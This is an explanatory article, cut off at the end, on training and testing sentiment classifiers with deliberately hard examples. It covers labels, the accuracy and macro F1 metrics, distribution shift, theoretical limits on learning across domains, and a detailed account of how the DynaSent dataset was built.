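# Training and testing sentiment classifiers on deliberately hard examples

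## Sentiment classification and the standard way of testing it

Sentiment classification is the task of labeling a text by its author's attitude. The simplest version uses the labels positive and negative, and a common extension adds neutral. The text can be a product review, a tweet or an editorial. The label can describe the author's overall attitude or their attitude toward a single person, product or policy that the text mentions. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2016), which describes one round of a yearly competition in classifying tweets, lists political science and market research among the fields that use such labels.

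Sentiment classifiers do well on the usual tests and less well on text from other sources. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *DynaSent* that models with outstanding benchmark results still fell short in real products. One proposed remedy is to train and test on hard examples, meaning texts that people label reliably but a current model gets wrong. Judging whether this works depends partly on understanding the usual tests and what a good score on them means.

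### Labels and where they come from

Three sentences about films show how the task varies in difficulty. A program could correctly classify "I liked every single minute of this film" just by spotting the word "liked". "I didn't like a single minute of this film" uses nearly the same words but is negative. In the third sentence, the writer mentions "slow and repetitive parts" but says the film has "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The sentence contains both criticism and praise, and its overall label is positive because the clause after "but" gives the writer's verdict.

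Socher, Perelygin and colleagues used these sentences in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013) to illustrate how the parts of a sentence combine. They also paired 21 positive sentences with their negations and counted how often a classifier's label correctly flipped to negative. The label flipped for 19% of the pairs with a classifier built on counts of words and word pairs, and for 71% with their own neural network, which combined words along the grammatical structure of the sentence. Negation can also soften a word without reversing its meaning. For example, "not terrible" is milder than "terrible" but does not mean "good".

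The two-label version of the task assumes that every text leans positive or negative, but many do not. Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, gave their annotators the tweet "Apple releases a new update of its OS" as an example of neutral. Adding a neutral label solves this problem but creates another, because the label may cover texts with no sentiment as well as texts with both positive and negative sentiment.

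Most labels come from star ratings, which are abundant and supplied by the reviewers themselves, so the researcher only has to choose cut-offs. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) labelled film reviews with at most 4 points out of 10 as negative and those with at least 7 as positive, and left out the rest. To convert five stars into three labels, Potts and colleagues treated one and two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four and five as positive. However, a rating covers a whole review, and a one-star restaurant review can contain a sentence praising the dessert.

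Researchers can also pay people to label the text. Socher and colleagues had three judges rate each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive, then merged the positions into five classes. Rosenthal and colleagues collected at least five judgements per tweet on a five-point scale. If three of five annotators agreed, the organisers used that label. Otherwise, they averaged the judgements and rounded the result to a point on the scale. These labels record how readers interpreted the text, which may differ from what its author meant.

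Five collections recur in the research on hard examples:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), from Socher and colleagues: 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with human labels in five classes.
- IMDb, from Maas and colleagues: 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative by star rating.
- Yelp, in the version of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*: 700,000 reviews of restaurants and other businesses in five star classes, with a two-class version of 598,000.
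- Amazon, also from Zhang and colleagues: 3.65 million product reviews in five star classes, with a two-class version of 4 million.
- SemEval tweets: in the 2017 English edition, 50,333 tweets for training and 12,284 for testing, with three labels.

The five classes of SST are easy to reduce to three or two. The software library AllenNLP, for example, groups the two lowest classes as negative and the two highest as positive, and either keeps the middle class as neutral or discards it.

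### Two ways to build a classifier

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained encoder. This is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, and that has already picked up a good deal about language by filling in hidden words in a huge body of unlabelled text. RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook released in 2019, is a much-used example, and Potts and colleagues built their classifiers on it. The researcher adds a small new layer, the classifier head, which converts the vector *h* into one probability per label:

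p = softmax(*Wh*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, and softmax rescales the scores in *Wh* to positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts these weights, and usually those of the encoder too, to reduce the loss −log p(*y*) on labelled texts, where p(*y*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label *y*. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the correct label has probability 0.9, and about 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. The network can learn any regularity in the training texts that lowers this loss, including regularities that have nothing to do with sentiment.

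Prompting involves no training on the task. The user gives a large language model an instruction, such as to label a review positive, negative or neutral, and takes the reply as the prediction. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) reports that these examples make the predictions more accurate and easier to control.

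Researchers still disagree about whether prompting or fine-tuning works better. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared prompted large models with small fine-tuned ones on 13 tasks and 26 datasets. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), the large models did satisfactorily on simple classification, worse than the small ones on subtler tasks, and clearly better where only a few labelled examples were available. The survey also cites a marketing study in which prompted models sometimes beat the established fine-tuned ones. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders did better on Turkish text with three labels.

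One difficulty is that a prompted model's score depends on the prompt. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking one model to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) warns that a comparison based on a single prompt can mislead, and that a test is no longer zero-shot if the prompt was chosen using labelled data. Several of these results also come from models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models outperform.

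### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly. It makes a classifier look better than it is when one class is large. In the 2017 SemEval test set, 5,937 of the 12,284 tweets are neutral, so a program that labels every tweet "neutral" has an accuracy of 48%.

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. For a given class, precision *P* is the share of texts predicted to be in the class that belong to it, and recall *R* is the share of texts belonging to the class that are predicted to be in it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either one is low. The program that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 65% on neutral and zero on the other two classes, so its macro F1 is only 22%.

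Now take 300 test texts, 100 in each of three classes, and a program that picks labels at random with equal odds. It will call about 100 texts positive, and about 33 of those will really be positive. Precision is then 33/100, recall is 33/100, and

F1 = (2 × 0.33 × 0.33) / (0.33 + 0.33) = 0.33.

The same holds for negative and neutral, so macro F1 and accuracy are both about 33%, which is the chance level for three balanced classes.

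Guessing among *n* classes gives an expected macro F1 of at most 1/*n*, whatever the class sizes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that a guesser reaches this maximum only by using each label as often as it occurs. If class *i* makes up a share *p* of the texts and the guesser uses that label for a share *q*, precision is *p* and recall is *q*. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score for that class, cannot exceed their ordinary mean, (*p* + *q*)/2, and the ordinary means add up to 1 over all the classes.

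Macro F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because two formulas share the name. The one worked through above is more common. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that a second is also in use, which averages precision and recall over the classes before taking the harmonic mean. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. SemEval's main measure in 2017 was recall averaged over the three classes, while earlier editions averaged F1 over the positive and negative classes only.

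### The standard evaluation

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who co-wrote the papers behind SST, IMDb and DynaSent, also teaches the subject. Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of lecture slides, breaks the usual evaluation into five steps:

1. Create a dataset from a single process, for instance by collecting reviews from one website.
2. Divide it, typically at random, into separate training and test sets, and put the test set aside.
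3. Develop the system on the training set.
4. Once all development is over, measure accuracy on the test set.
5. Report the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalise.

Developers normally hold back another part of the data, the development set, to compare versions of a system while they build it. In a course notebook, Potts advises using even this set sparingly, because a system tuned too closely to it will do worse on the test set.

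The fifth step assumes that the training texts, the test texts and future texts are all independent draws from one distribution. If that is true, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy, with a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*) for accuracy *a* on *N* test texts. The best classifier of Maas and colleagues reached 88.89% on the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is very precise, but it applies only to strongly worded film reviews on one website. It may not hold for tweets about the same films, or even for lukewarm IMDb reviews, which the researchers had removed from the collection.

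### Distribution shift, label shift and shortcuts

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the texts a model is later applied to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, write P₀ for the original distribution and P̃ for the new one, and distinguish a shift in the inputs, P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X), from a shift in the labels, P₀(Y) ≠ P̃(Y). Applying a classifier trained on film reviews to tweets involves a shift in inputs, because tweets are shorter and express feeling in other ways. The shift can also be much smaller, such as from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones.

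A same-source test uses examples split off from the same collection as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Rosenthal and colleagues collected new tweets for their 2017 test, on topics that did not occur in the training data, so even this standard benchmark contains some distribution shift.

It also contains label shift. Negative tweets make up about 16% of the training data and 32% of the test data. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of positive and neutral tweets right but only 50% of negative ones. Its overall accuracy is about 75% on the training mixture and 70% on the test mixture, even though its accuracy on each kind of tweet is the same in both.

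In a looser sense, label shift is a change in what a label means, or formally a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the text. Potts and colleagues had five crowdworkers relabel each sentence in the SST development set, with separate options for no sentiment and mixed sentiment. Of the 229 sentences labeled neutral in SST, only 44 got a majority for no sentiment, while 64 got a majority for positive, 57 for negative and 39 for mixed, and 25 had no majority. Such differences make scores harder to compare across datasets, because a model can lose points on "neutral" when two teams of annotators used the word differently.

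Shortcut features are properties of a text that predict the label in one collection but are unrelated to the task. Maas and colleagues found an example in an older set of 2,000 film reviews. Many films had several reviews, and the reviewers often agreed. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had only positive or only negative ones. When researchers split the set at random, about half of the test reviews had a counterpart in the training data with the same film and the same label, so a classifier could score well by memorising the names of characters. A random split cannot expose such a shortcut, because the same coincidence appears in both the training and test data. Maas and colleagues therefore used different films for training and testing in IMDb, which removed this shortcut but not others that might be common to film reviews in general.

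### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers use "adversarial" for two different kinds of hard example. One kind is text that people write to fool a model. For example, a crowdworker for DynaSent wrote "This concept is really cool in name only", which the classifier labelled positive but three of five other people labelled negative. The sentence is new, and its label comes from people who read it in its final form.

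In the other usage, an algorithm takes an existing text with a known label and searches for a small change that flips the model's prediction. The change may swap two letters, as in "plcae" for "place", or replace a word with a synonym. Because the search targets a particular model's predictions, the examples differ from one model to the next. The changed text typically keeps its original label, though Li and colleagues point out that this label is sometimes no longer correct. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test texts for which the algorithm finds a change that works.

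The term "adversarial training" is also ambiguous. It can mean adding human-written hard examples to the training data, or training on the worst perturbation of each text that a search can find.

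## Why hard examples should help: the argument and its premises

Researchers make two separate claims for hard examples. The testing claim is that a test made of them tells more about how a classifier will do on real text than a same-source test does. The training claim is that adding them to the training data produces a classifier that does better on real text. The argument for both has five premises:

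1. A same-source test has the same shortcuts and gaps as the training data.
2. Rare phenomena barely affect the average loss, so training neglects them.
3. A model's failures show where the gaps are.
4. Training on those failures teaches the model a general rule, and not only the examples themselves.
5. The phenomena found this way matter in real use.

The training claim needs all five premises. The testing claim is easier to defend because it doesn't need premise 4. A test only has to find errors, regardless of what a model would learn from them. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced a web platform on which people try to fool live models. They considered the method "obviously useful for evaluation" but were less sure that the data it yields is good for training in general.

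### What a same-source test can miss

A random split between training and test data hides gaps in a collection, as well as shortcuts such as relying on the names of film characters. If the reviews on a website contain no sarcasm, a classifier's inability to handle sarcasm does not lower its test score. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about error analysis, where a developer who reads through a system's mistakes on data from the same source as the training data is unlikely to meet every phenomenon of interest.

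A researcher could also look for a classifier's weaknesses without deliberately hard examples, by collecting a test set from another source or by sorting an ordinary test set by phenomenon and scoring each part. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, sorted the two-label version of SST by negation. RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it. They then read the 263 validation sentences that contained a negation and counted the negation as important if removing it would change the correct label. The "not" in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is important, while the "un-" in "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" is unimportant, as were 63% of the negations. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important, a weakness that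 the average score on the ordinary test set had hidden.

Sorting has limits too. Only about 97 of those sentences have an important negation, so the standard error of the score is roughly 3.5 percentage points, and a rarer phenomenon would leave even fewer sentences. Sorting also works only for phenomena that somebody has thought of, whereas people trying to fool a model may come across new ones.

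### Why training might neglect rare phenomena

The overall error rate of a classifier *f*, or its risk, is a weighted sum over kinds of input:

R(*f*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ(*f*)

Here *w*ₖ is the share of inputs of kind *k*, *r*ₖ(*f*) is the error rate on that kind, and the shares add up to 1. The average training loss has the same form, but it uses the shares in the training data and replaces the error rate on each kind with the average loss. A kind with a small share therefore has little effect on the total.

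Ettinger and colleagues argued that if a linguistic phenomenon is rare enough in a collection, the standard approach leaves it unaddressed, and the resulting systems are brittle when it does occur. Their example was a system that ignores negation because negations are fairly infrequent and mishandling them hardly changes the loss. They contrasted such systems with young children, who learn subtle distinctions from very few examples.

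Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of the training texts contain a negation that affects the label. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.2 to 0.8 on all of these texts would reduce the average loss by 0.028. A much smaller improvement on the other 98%, from 0.93 to 0.96, would reduce it slightly more, by 0.031.

However, a large network can make both improvements. Once it fits the ordinary texts well, most of the remaining loss comes from the texts it still gets wrong. A text whose correct label has probability 0.01 adds as much loss as more than forty texts at 0.9. Pretraining also exposes an encoder to a great deal of negation before it is trained on any labelled reviews. The SST result fits this objection. A classifier that ignored negation would mislabel nearly every sentence in which negation is important, so an F1 of 0.86 means that RoBERTa had learned most of what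 it needed to handle negation.

The other tasks that Hossain and colleagues examined give the premise some support. In three collections where more than 95% of the negations were unimportant, RoBERTa's scores were 0.19 to 0.28 lower on the important ones. In SST and a set of multiple-choice questions, where negation mattered more often, they were 0.09 and 0.15 lower. Hossain and colleagues compared the drops in relative terms and called the link weak, and five collections for different tasks are limited evidence.

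They also found negation in 16% of the SST items, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English. This comparison probably makes negation in SST look rarer than it is, because the version they used includes phrases cut from the sentences, and a short phrase is less likely to contain a negation. They counted 70,042 items, but SST has only 11,855 sentences.

### What failures reveal

Sorting a model's errors by cause helps a developer more than an accuracy figure does, because it can show where the model is weak. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) sorted the errors of sentiment classifiers this way. Negation accounted for 97 errors, comparisons for 68, and sarcasm or irony for 58. Another 50 came from "shifters", words such as "abandon" or "lessen" that make a positive phrase more negative.

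Failures that people produce on purpose are harder to interpret, because they depend on where people looked. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write questions about short passages. Some workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote without a model. Of 1,130 questions that fooled the model, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in an ordinary set of the same size. The workers had probably noticed that the model was good at dates and people, and asked about other things. The method is partly meant to steer workers towards the model's weaknesses, but the bonus also favoured questions that were quick to write.

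Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* that modern models are too complex for people to work out accurately by hand which inputs will cause the worst failures. They added that test sets written by crowdworkers differ from ordinary text in several ways at once, so the cause of a low score is unclear. They preferred to have an algorithm search for failures along one dimension at a time, such as spelling or grammar.

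Some apparent failures are not real failures. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write sentences to fool a model at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the submissions. Other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of these cases, or 9.5% of all submissions. Some of the rest may have been mistakes by the writer. Without this kind of check, a collection of failures would contain many wrong labels, which would harm a test set and do even more harm in training.

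### From examples to a general rule

Nie and colleagues proposed repeating the process. People write examples that fool the current model, the researchers train a stronger model on them, and people then try to fool the new model. Each round also supplies a new test set, giving researchers a "moving post" to aim at instead of a fixed benchmark that models soon master. This produces lasting progress only if the model learns something from each round that applies beyond that round's examples.

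Their own results suggest that it learned fairly little of that kind. A model based on BERT, an earlier pretrained encoder, scored 0% on the first-round test, which consisted entirely of its own errors. With the first round's training examples added, it scored 44.2%. But on the second- and third-round tests, where guessing would give 33%, its scores rose only from 28.9% to 32.6% and from 28.8% to 29.3%. With training examples from all three rounds, it scored 57.2%, 49.0% and 46.1% on the three tests.

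Two features of the design make these figures harder to interpret. People wrote the second-round examples against a model already trained on the first round, so the second test had few examples that first-round training could help with, which makes the premise look weaker than it is. On the other hand, almost any retraining would have raised the score of 0%, because the first test consisted of examples that one particular network had got wrong.

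Older experiments also had mixed results. Potts lists one in which training on hard examples helped with those examples but not with simple variants of them. In another, a model classified nearly all the hard examples in its training set correctly but was no more robust on the test set. In a third, training on algorithm-generated paraphrases made models more robust to changes in sentence structure.

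A model trained on hard examples may swap an old shortcut for a new one. Suppose most of the negated sentences in a batch of hard examples are negative, such as "not good" and "not worth the money". A classifier can reduce its loss on them by treating "not" as a negative word. It will then do well on a test collected in the same way, but mislabel "not bad at all". Kiela and colleagues raised a related worry, that writers concentrate on a model's latest weakness while the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. They advised that developers keep testing on all the earlier rounds and mix hard examples with ordinary ones in training.

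### A limit on learning from other data

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled examples from a source distribution Q and unlabelled examples from a target distribution P, and has to predict the labels in P. They considered three assumptions that might make this possible:

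- *Similar inputs.* The inputs from Q and P are hard to tell apart using the kinds of classifier available to the learner.
- *A shared solution.* At least one of those classifiers has a low error rate on both distributions.
- *Covariate shift.* The labelling rule is the same in both, so that P(*y*|*x*) = Q(*y*|*x*) for every input *x*.

Similar inputs and a shared solution are enough for learning to succeed. If either is missing, assuming covariate shift does not make up for it. Ben-David and colleagues proved that any learning method, given any amount of data, will then in some cases have at least a 50% chance of mislabelling at least half of the target inputs, which is no better than random guessing in a task with two labels.

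The proof compares two worlds that look identical to the learner. The source labels are the same in both, but every target input has opposite labels in the two worlds. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A sentiment version might use film reviews as the source and tweets saying "that was sick" as the target. The tweets could be praise in one scenario and express disgust in another. If the word "sick" never appears in the reviews, they contain no evidence about which scenario is true. Covariate shift is a much weaker assumption than it sounds, because it holds in both scenarios just by virtue of no text occurring in both collections.

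A natural response is to give extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues built two tasks to show that this can help or hurt. In both, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks a threshold, labeling everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. The training labels are all 1 except for a narrow band of 0s near the top of the range. The target inputs all lie above that band.

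Ordinary training puts the threshold at the bottom of the band, so the target inputs all get label 0. Reweighting moves the threshold to the top of the band, so they all get label 1. With enough data, reweighting therefore reduces the error rate from 100% to almost zero in the task where the correct target label is 1, and raises it from almost zero to 100% in the task where the correct label is 0. The training data are the same in both tasks, so they can't be used to determine which task the learner has been given.

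Adding hard examples also reweights the training data, since it puts more of the data where the current model fails. The theorems apply only to learners without labelled examples from the target. Hard examples have labels, but they are not a sample of real use, because people wrote or chose them to fool a model. The argument therefore needs a further assumption that connects them to the text the classifier will be used on.

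Kaushik and colleagues noted that few papers in the field state their premises. Most implicitly assume that each text has one right label and that the labelling rule is the same everywhere. Neither assumption is safe for sentiment, where annotators disagree and "neutral" can mean different things in different collections.

The simplest way around the theorems is to label some target texts. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how best to weight source and target data when some target labels exist. The weighting depends on how far apart the distributions are, how many examples each has, and how complex the classifiers are. The guarantee is always at least as good as the one for target data alone. A random sample from the place of use is therefore a serious alternative to a set of hard examples for someone with a small budget.

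### How the benefit depends on the inputs met in use

Even if a model learns the general rule, it may be a rule that seldom matters. Take an invented classifier that gets 96% of ordinary sentences right but only 20% of negated ones. After retraining on hard examples, it gets 94% of ordinary sentences and 80% of negated ones right. Its overall accuracy is 1 − R(*f*), which depends on the share *w* of negated sentences in use:

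- before retraining: 0.96(1 − *w*) + 0.20*w*
- after retraining: 0.94(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w*

| Share of negated inputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 3.2% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 15% | 84.6% | 91.9% |

Retraining loses 2 points on ordinary sentences and gains 60 on negated ones. If *w* is the share of negated sentences, retraining breaks even when 2(1 − *w*) = 60*w*, which gives *w* = 2/62, or about 3.2%. In general, with a loss of *c* points and a gain of *g*, the break-even share is *c*/(*c* + *g*). Whether the retrained model is better for a particular user therefore depends on how many of the sentences they classify are negated.

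The example favors retraining, because few classifiers score as low as 20% on negation. RoBERTa's F1 on SST was only 9 points lower with important negations than with unimportant ones. Suppose retraining closed that gap but lowered performance on other sentences by 2 points, and F1 behaved like accuracy. The break-even share of sentences with important negations would then be 2/11, or 18%. In general English, 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences contain a negation. If 37% of those negations are important, as in SST, between 8% and 11% of sentences contain an important negation, and retraining would make the classifier worse overall. If the loss on other sentences were only half a point, the break-even share would be about 5%, and retraining would make the classifier better overall. So whether hard examples help may depend as much on how little they reduce performance on ordinary sentences as on how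 much they improve it on hard ones.

A defender of hard examples can reply that average accuracy is the wrong goal. Kiela and colleagues argued that a system's worst-case performance matters more than its average performance in critical settings. Ettinger and colleagues added that some users will try to break any released system for fun, which makes hard inputs more common in use than in a collection of reviews.

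If some errors do more harm than others, the formula can also account for this by multiplying each term by the harm from an error of that kind. If misreading a negated sentence is five times as harmful as misreading an ordinary one, the break-even share in the invented example falls from 3.2% to 0.7%. This is a good reply when errors differ in harm, but it is little help to a company that only wants to know what share of its reviews is positive.

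Before anyone writes a test, Tan and colleagues would ask who will use the system, in what context and in which varieties of language. The answers determine which dimensions to test and what score is acceptable on each. They also separate average-case tests, which estimate expected performance on a phenomenon, from worst-case tests, which look for the lowest performance. Neither kind of test measures how common the phenomenon is in real use, so someone still has to measure that.

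### What would count against the hypothesis

A low score on hard examples doesn't support either claim, because the examples were chosen to produce low scores. If the score rises after training on similar examples, that is weak evidence, because the classifier may have learned a new shortcut.

A fair test of the training claim compares two classifiers. One is trained with extra hard examples and the other with the same number of extra ordinary examples, because more data of any kind may help. Both then label a random sample of texts from the intended use. If the classifier trained with hard examples is no more accurate, over several sources and repeated training runs, the training claim is wrong for those uses. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar comparison for question answering, and the results were mostly unfavourable for hard examples.

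The samples have to be large. Distinguishing 94.5% from 93.7%, as in the invented example, takes about 7,000 labelled texts per classifier if each is tested on a separate sample.

The pattern of results can also show which premise failed. If the model improves only on hard tests collected in the same way as its training examples, it did not learn the general rule. If it improves on negated sentences from real text but not in overall accuracy, it learned the rule, but either those sentences are too rare to raise the overall score or losses on other sentences offset the gain.

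To check the claim about testing, a researcher could rank a dozen classifiers three times, by their scores on a same-source test, on a hard test and on labelled texts from real use. If the claim is right, the hard-test ranking will be closer to the real-use ranking than the same-source ranking is. If it is no closer, the hard test may still be useful for finding particular faults, but it is a poor guide to which classifier to use.

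## DynaSent: collecting sentences that fool a classifier and retraining on them

Potts and colleagues built DynaSent in two rounds, alternating data collection and retraining as Nie and colleagues had done for natural language inference. In Round 1, they used a classifier to find sentences in Yelp reviews that it would probably get wrong. They retrained it with those sentences added, and in Round 2 crowdworkers tried to fool the new version. The dataset contains 121,634 English sentences, each labeled by five people.

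### Searching reviews for a classifier's mistakes

The starting classifier, Model 0, is RoBERTa with a classifier head that labels texts as positive, negative or neutral. Potts and colleagues trained it on SST, IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and 3,771 customer reviews. Yelp and Amazon supplied 3.65 million of the 3.84 million training texts, so nearly all the labels came from star ratings. On test data from SST, Yelp and Amazon, Model 0 had F1 scores of 84 to 91 on positive and negative texts, but only 44 to 59 on neutral ones.

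The researchers used star ratings to find likely mistakes by Model 0 without paying people to read millions of sentences. They ran the model on individual sentences from a Yelp release with about 8 million reviews. Half of the sentences they kept were either from one-star reviews and labelled positive by the model, or from five-star reviews and labelled negative. A sentence can differ in attitude from its review, so such a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is wrong, and people had to label every sentence they kept.

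Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labeled each sentence as positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed. The "no sentiment" answers became DynaSent's neutral label. Potts and colleagues gave workers "The book is 972 pages long" as an example of no sentiment and "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough" as an example of mixed. If a sentence contained both praise and criticism but one clearly outweighed the other, they asked workers to choose the stronger side.

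The researchers removed workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and had other people relabel their sentences. This threshold is lenient, since someone clicking at random among four options would disagree about 75% of the time. The final dataset also keeps only the answers of the workers who agreed most with the others, which leaves 608,170 of the 808,289 labels collected over both rounds. Potts and colleagues acknowledged that this filtering may have removed people who read the sentences differently as well as people who were careless. At 25 cents for ten sentences, all the labels collected cost about $20,000.

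These are some of the training sentences from both rounds, with the prediction of the model in use at the time:

| Sentence | Round | Model's label | Labels from five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was very mistaken, it was much more! | 1 | negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| However there is a 2 hr seating time limit. | 1 | positive | 3 negative, 1 mixed, 1 neutral |
| I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later. | 1 | negative | 4 neutral, 1 positive |
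| Good food nasty attitude by hostesses. | 1 | negative | 3 mixed, 2 negative |
| Not much of a cocktail menu that I saw. | 1 | negative | 5 negative |
| I REALLY wanted to like this place | 2 | neutral | 3 negative, 1 mixed, 1 positive |
| Prices are basically like garage sale prices. | 2 | negative | 3 positive, 1 neutral, 1 negative |
| The retail store is closed for now at least. | 2 | negative | 5 neutral |
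| once upon a time the model made a super decision. | 2 | neutral | 5 positive |

Some of these sentences are hard because the reader has to infer the attitude. For example, a reviewer who writes that they "REALLY wanted to like" a restaurant implies that they didn't. Others, such as the one about scheduling work, are plain statements of fact that the model classified as positive or negative but people considered neutral.

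A sentence gets a majority label if at least three of the five people agree. In 47% of Round 1 sentences, the majority label was positive, negative or neutral and Model 0 had predicted something else. This percentage is called the fooling rate, although nobody wrote the sentences to fool the model. The researchers deliberately favoured sentences that Model 0 was likely to get wrong, so the rate does not estimate how often it errs on Yelp in general.

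### A test set with a score fixed in advance

Round 1 has 94,459 training sentences, and 3,600 each for development and testing. For the development and test sets, Potts and colleagues used only sentences whose label at least four people agreed on, with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral ones. They balanced the sets so that the star rating of the original review didn't help predict the label. They also chose the sentences so that Model 0 would perform exactly at chance, with an F1 of 33.3 in each class and 1,200 of the 3,600 test sentences labelled correctly.

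The researchers therefore set the score of 33.3 as a baseline, so the gap between it and Model 0's 79.7 on Yelp reviews does not show a collapse in performance.

DynaSent estimates human performance by shuffling the five labels of each sentence to create five imaginary annotators, scoring each against the majority label and averaging the results. This gave a macro F1 of 88. The estimate could hardly have been much below 80, because at least four of the five labels on every test sentence matched the majority. It may also understate what a careful reader can do, since 614 of the 1,280 workers in this comparison never disagreed with the majority.

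### Retraining with all five labels

The retrained classifier, Model 1, starts again from RoBERTa's pretrained weights. Potts and colleagues added the Round 1 sentences to the training data, and cut Yelp from 650,000 reviews to 90,000 and Amazon from 3 million to 400,000. They left out all two-star and four-star reviews as too ambiguous. They repeated the SST data three times and the Round 1 data twice, so that Round 1 made up about half of the roughly 2 million training items.

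Model 1 learned from all five labels of each Round 1 sentence instead of only the majority label. The sentence enters the training data once for each label it received. If *n*ₖ of its *N* copies have label *k*, and the model gives that label the probability *p*ₖ, the sentence adds this much to the loss:

−Σₖ *n*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The sum is smallest when *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*N*. A sentence with four neutral labels and one positive label therefore trains the model towards 80% neutral and 20% positive. Potts and colleagues found that training on all the labels consistently gave slightly better models than training on majority labels. It also let them use the 10,071 training sentences without a majority.

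The classifier has no "mixed" output, so each mixed label became two copies of the sentence, one positive and one negative. "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" received three mixed labels and two negative ones, so it became three positive copies and five negative ones. The model learns to give it a probability of 3/8 for positive, 5/8 for negative and zero for neutral. A three-star review with the same content would count as neutral in the Yelp and Amazon data, so Model 1's training data contain conflicting labels for the same kind of text.

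### Writing sentences to fool Model 1

Round 2 took place on Dynabench, the web platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced. A worker picks a label and tries to write a sentence that other people would give that label but Model 1 would not. The worker sees the model's prediction right away and has up to ten attempts. According to Kiela and colleagues, the platform also shows the model's probabilities and can estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction.

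Workers could write a sentence from scratch or edit a prompt, which was a real sentence from a Yelp review. In their instructions, Potts and colleagues showed workers how a small change can turn praise into criticism. The prompt "The team did a great job" becomes "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted", which still contains "did a great job" and so might mislead a classifier. Workers earned 30 cents per task and another 30 cents if five other people confirmed that the sentence had fooled the model.

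Only about 19% of the sentences fooled Model 1. Potts and colleagues gave three reasons. The model was hard to fool, so many workers ran out of attempts. Some workers misunderstood the goal and submitted sentences that the model handled correctly. Others wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, which didn't count as successes even though the model cannot predict that label. Mixed was the majority label for 18% of the Round 2 training sentences, compared with 4% in Round 1.

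Kiela and colleagues reported a much higher error rate of 35% for the same number of sentences (19,975). They may have counted every sentence whose majority label was mixed as an error, which would raise the error rate from 19% to about 36%, but they did not describe how they treated such sentences.

Most Round 2 sentences did not fool Model 1, because the researchers kept the unsuccessful attempts along with the roughly 3,800 sentences that did. One unsuccessful attempt was "I want to share a horrible experience here", which the model correctly labelled negative. A model trained on DynaSent therefore learns from both hard and ordinary sentences, and any benefit could come from either.

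Written examples also cost more than harvested ones. Five labels cost 12.5 cents, so at a 47% fooling rate, each hard sentence in Round 1 cost about 27 cents in labels. In Round 2, where the fooling rate was 19%, the labels cost about 66 cents per hard sentence, and the writer received at least another 60 cents. These figures leave out the labels that the researchers discarded, but they suggest that a hard sentence cost more than four times as much to write as to find.

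### Why the researchers dropped unprompted writing

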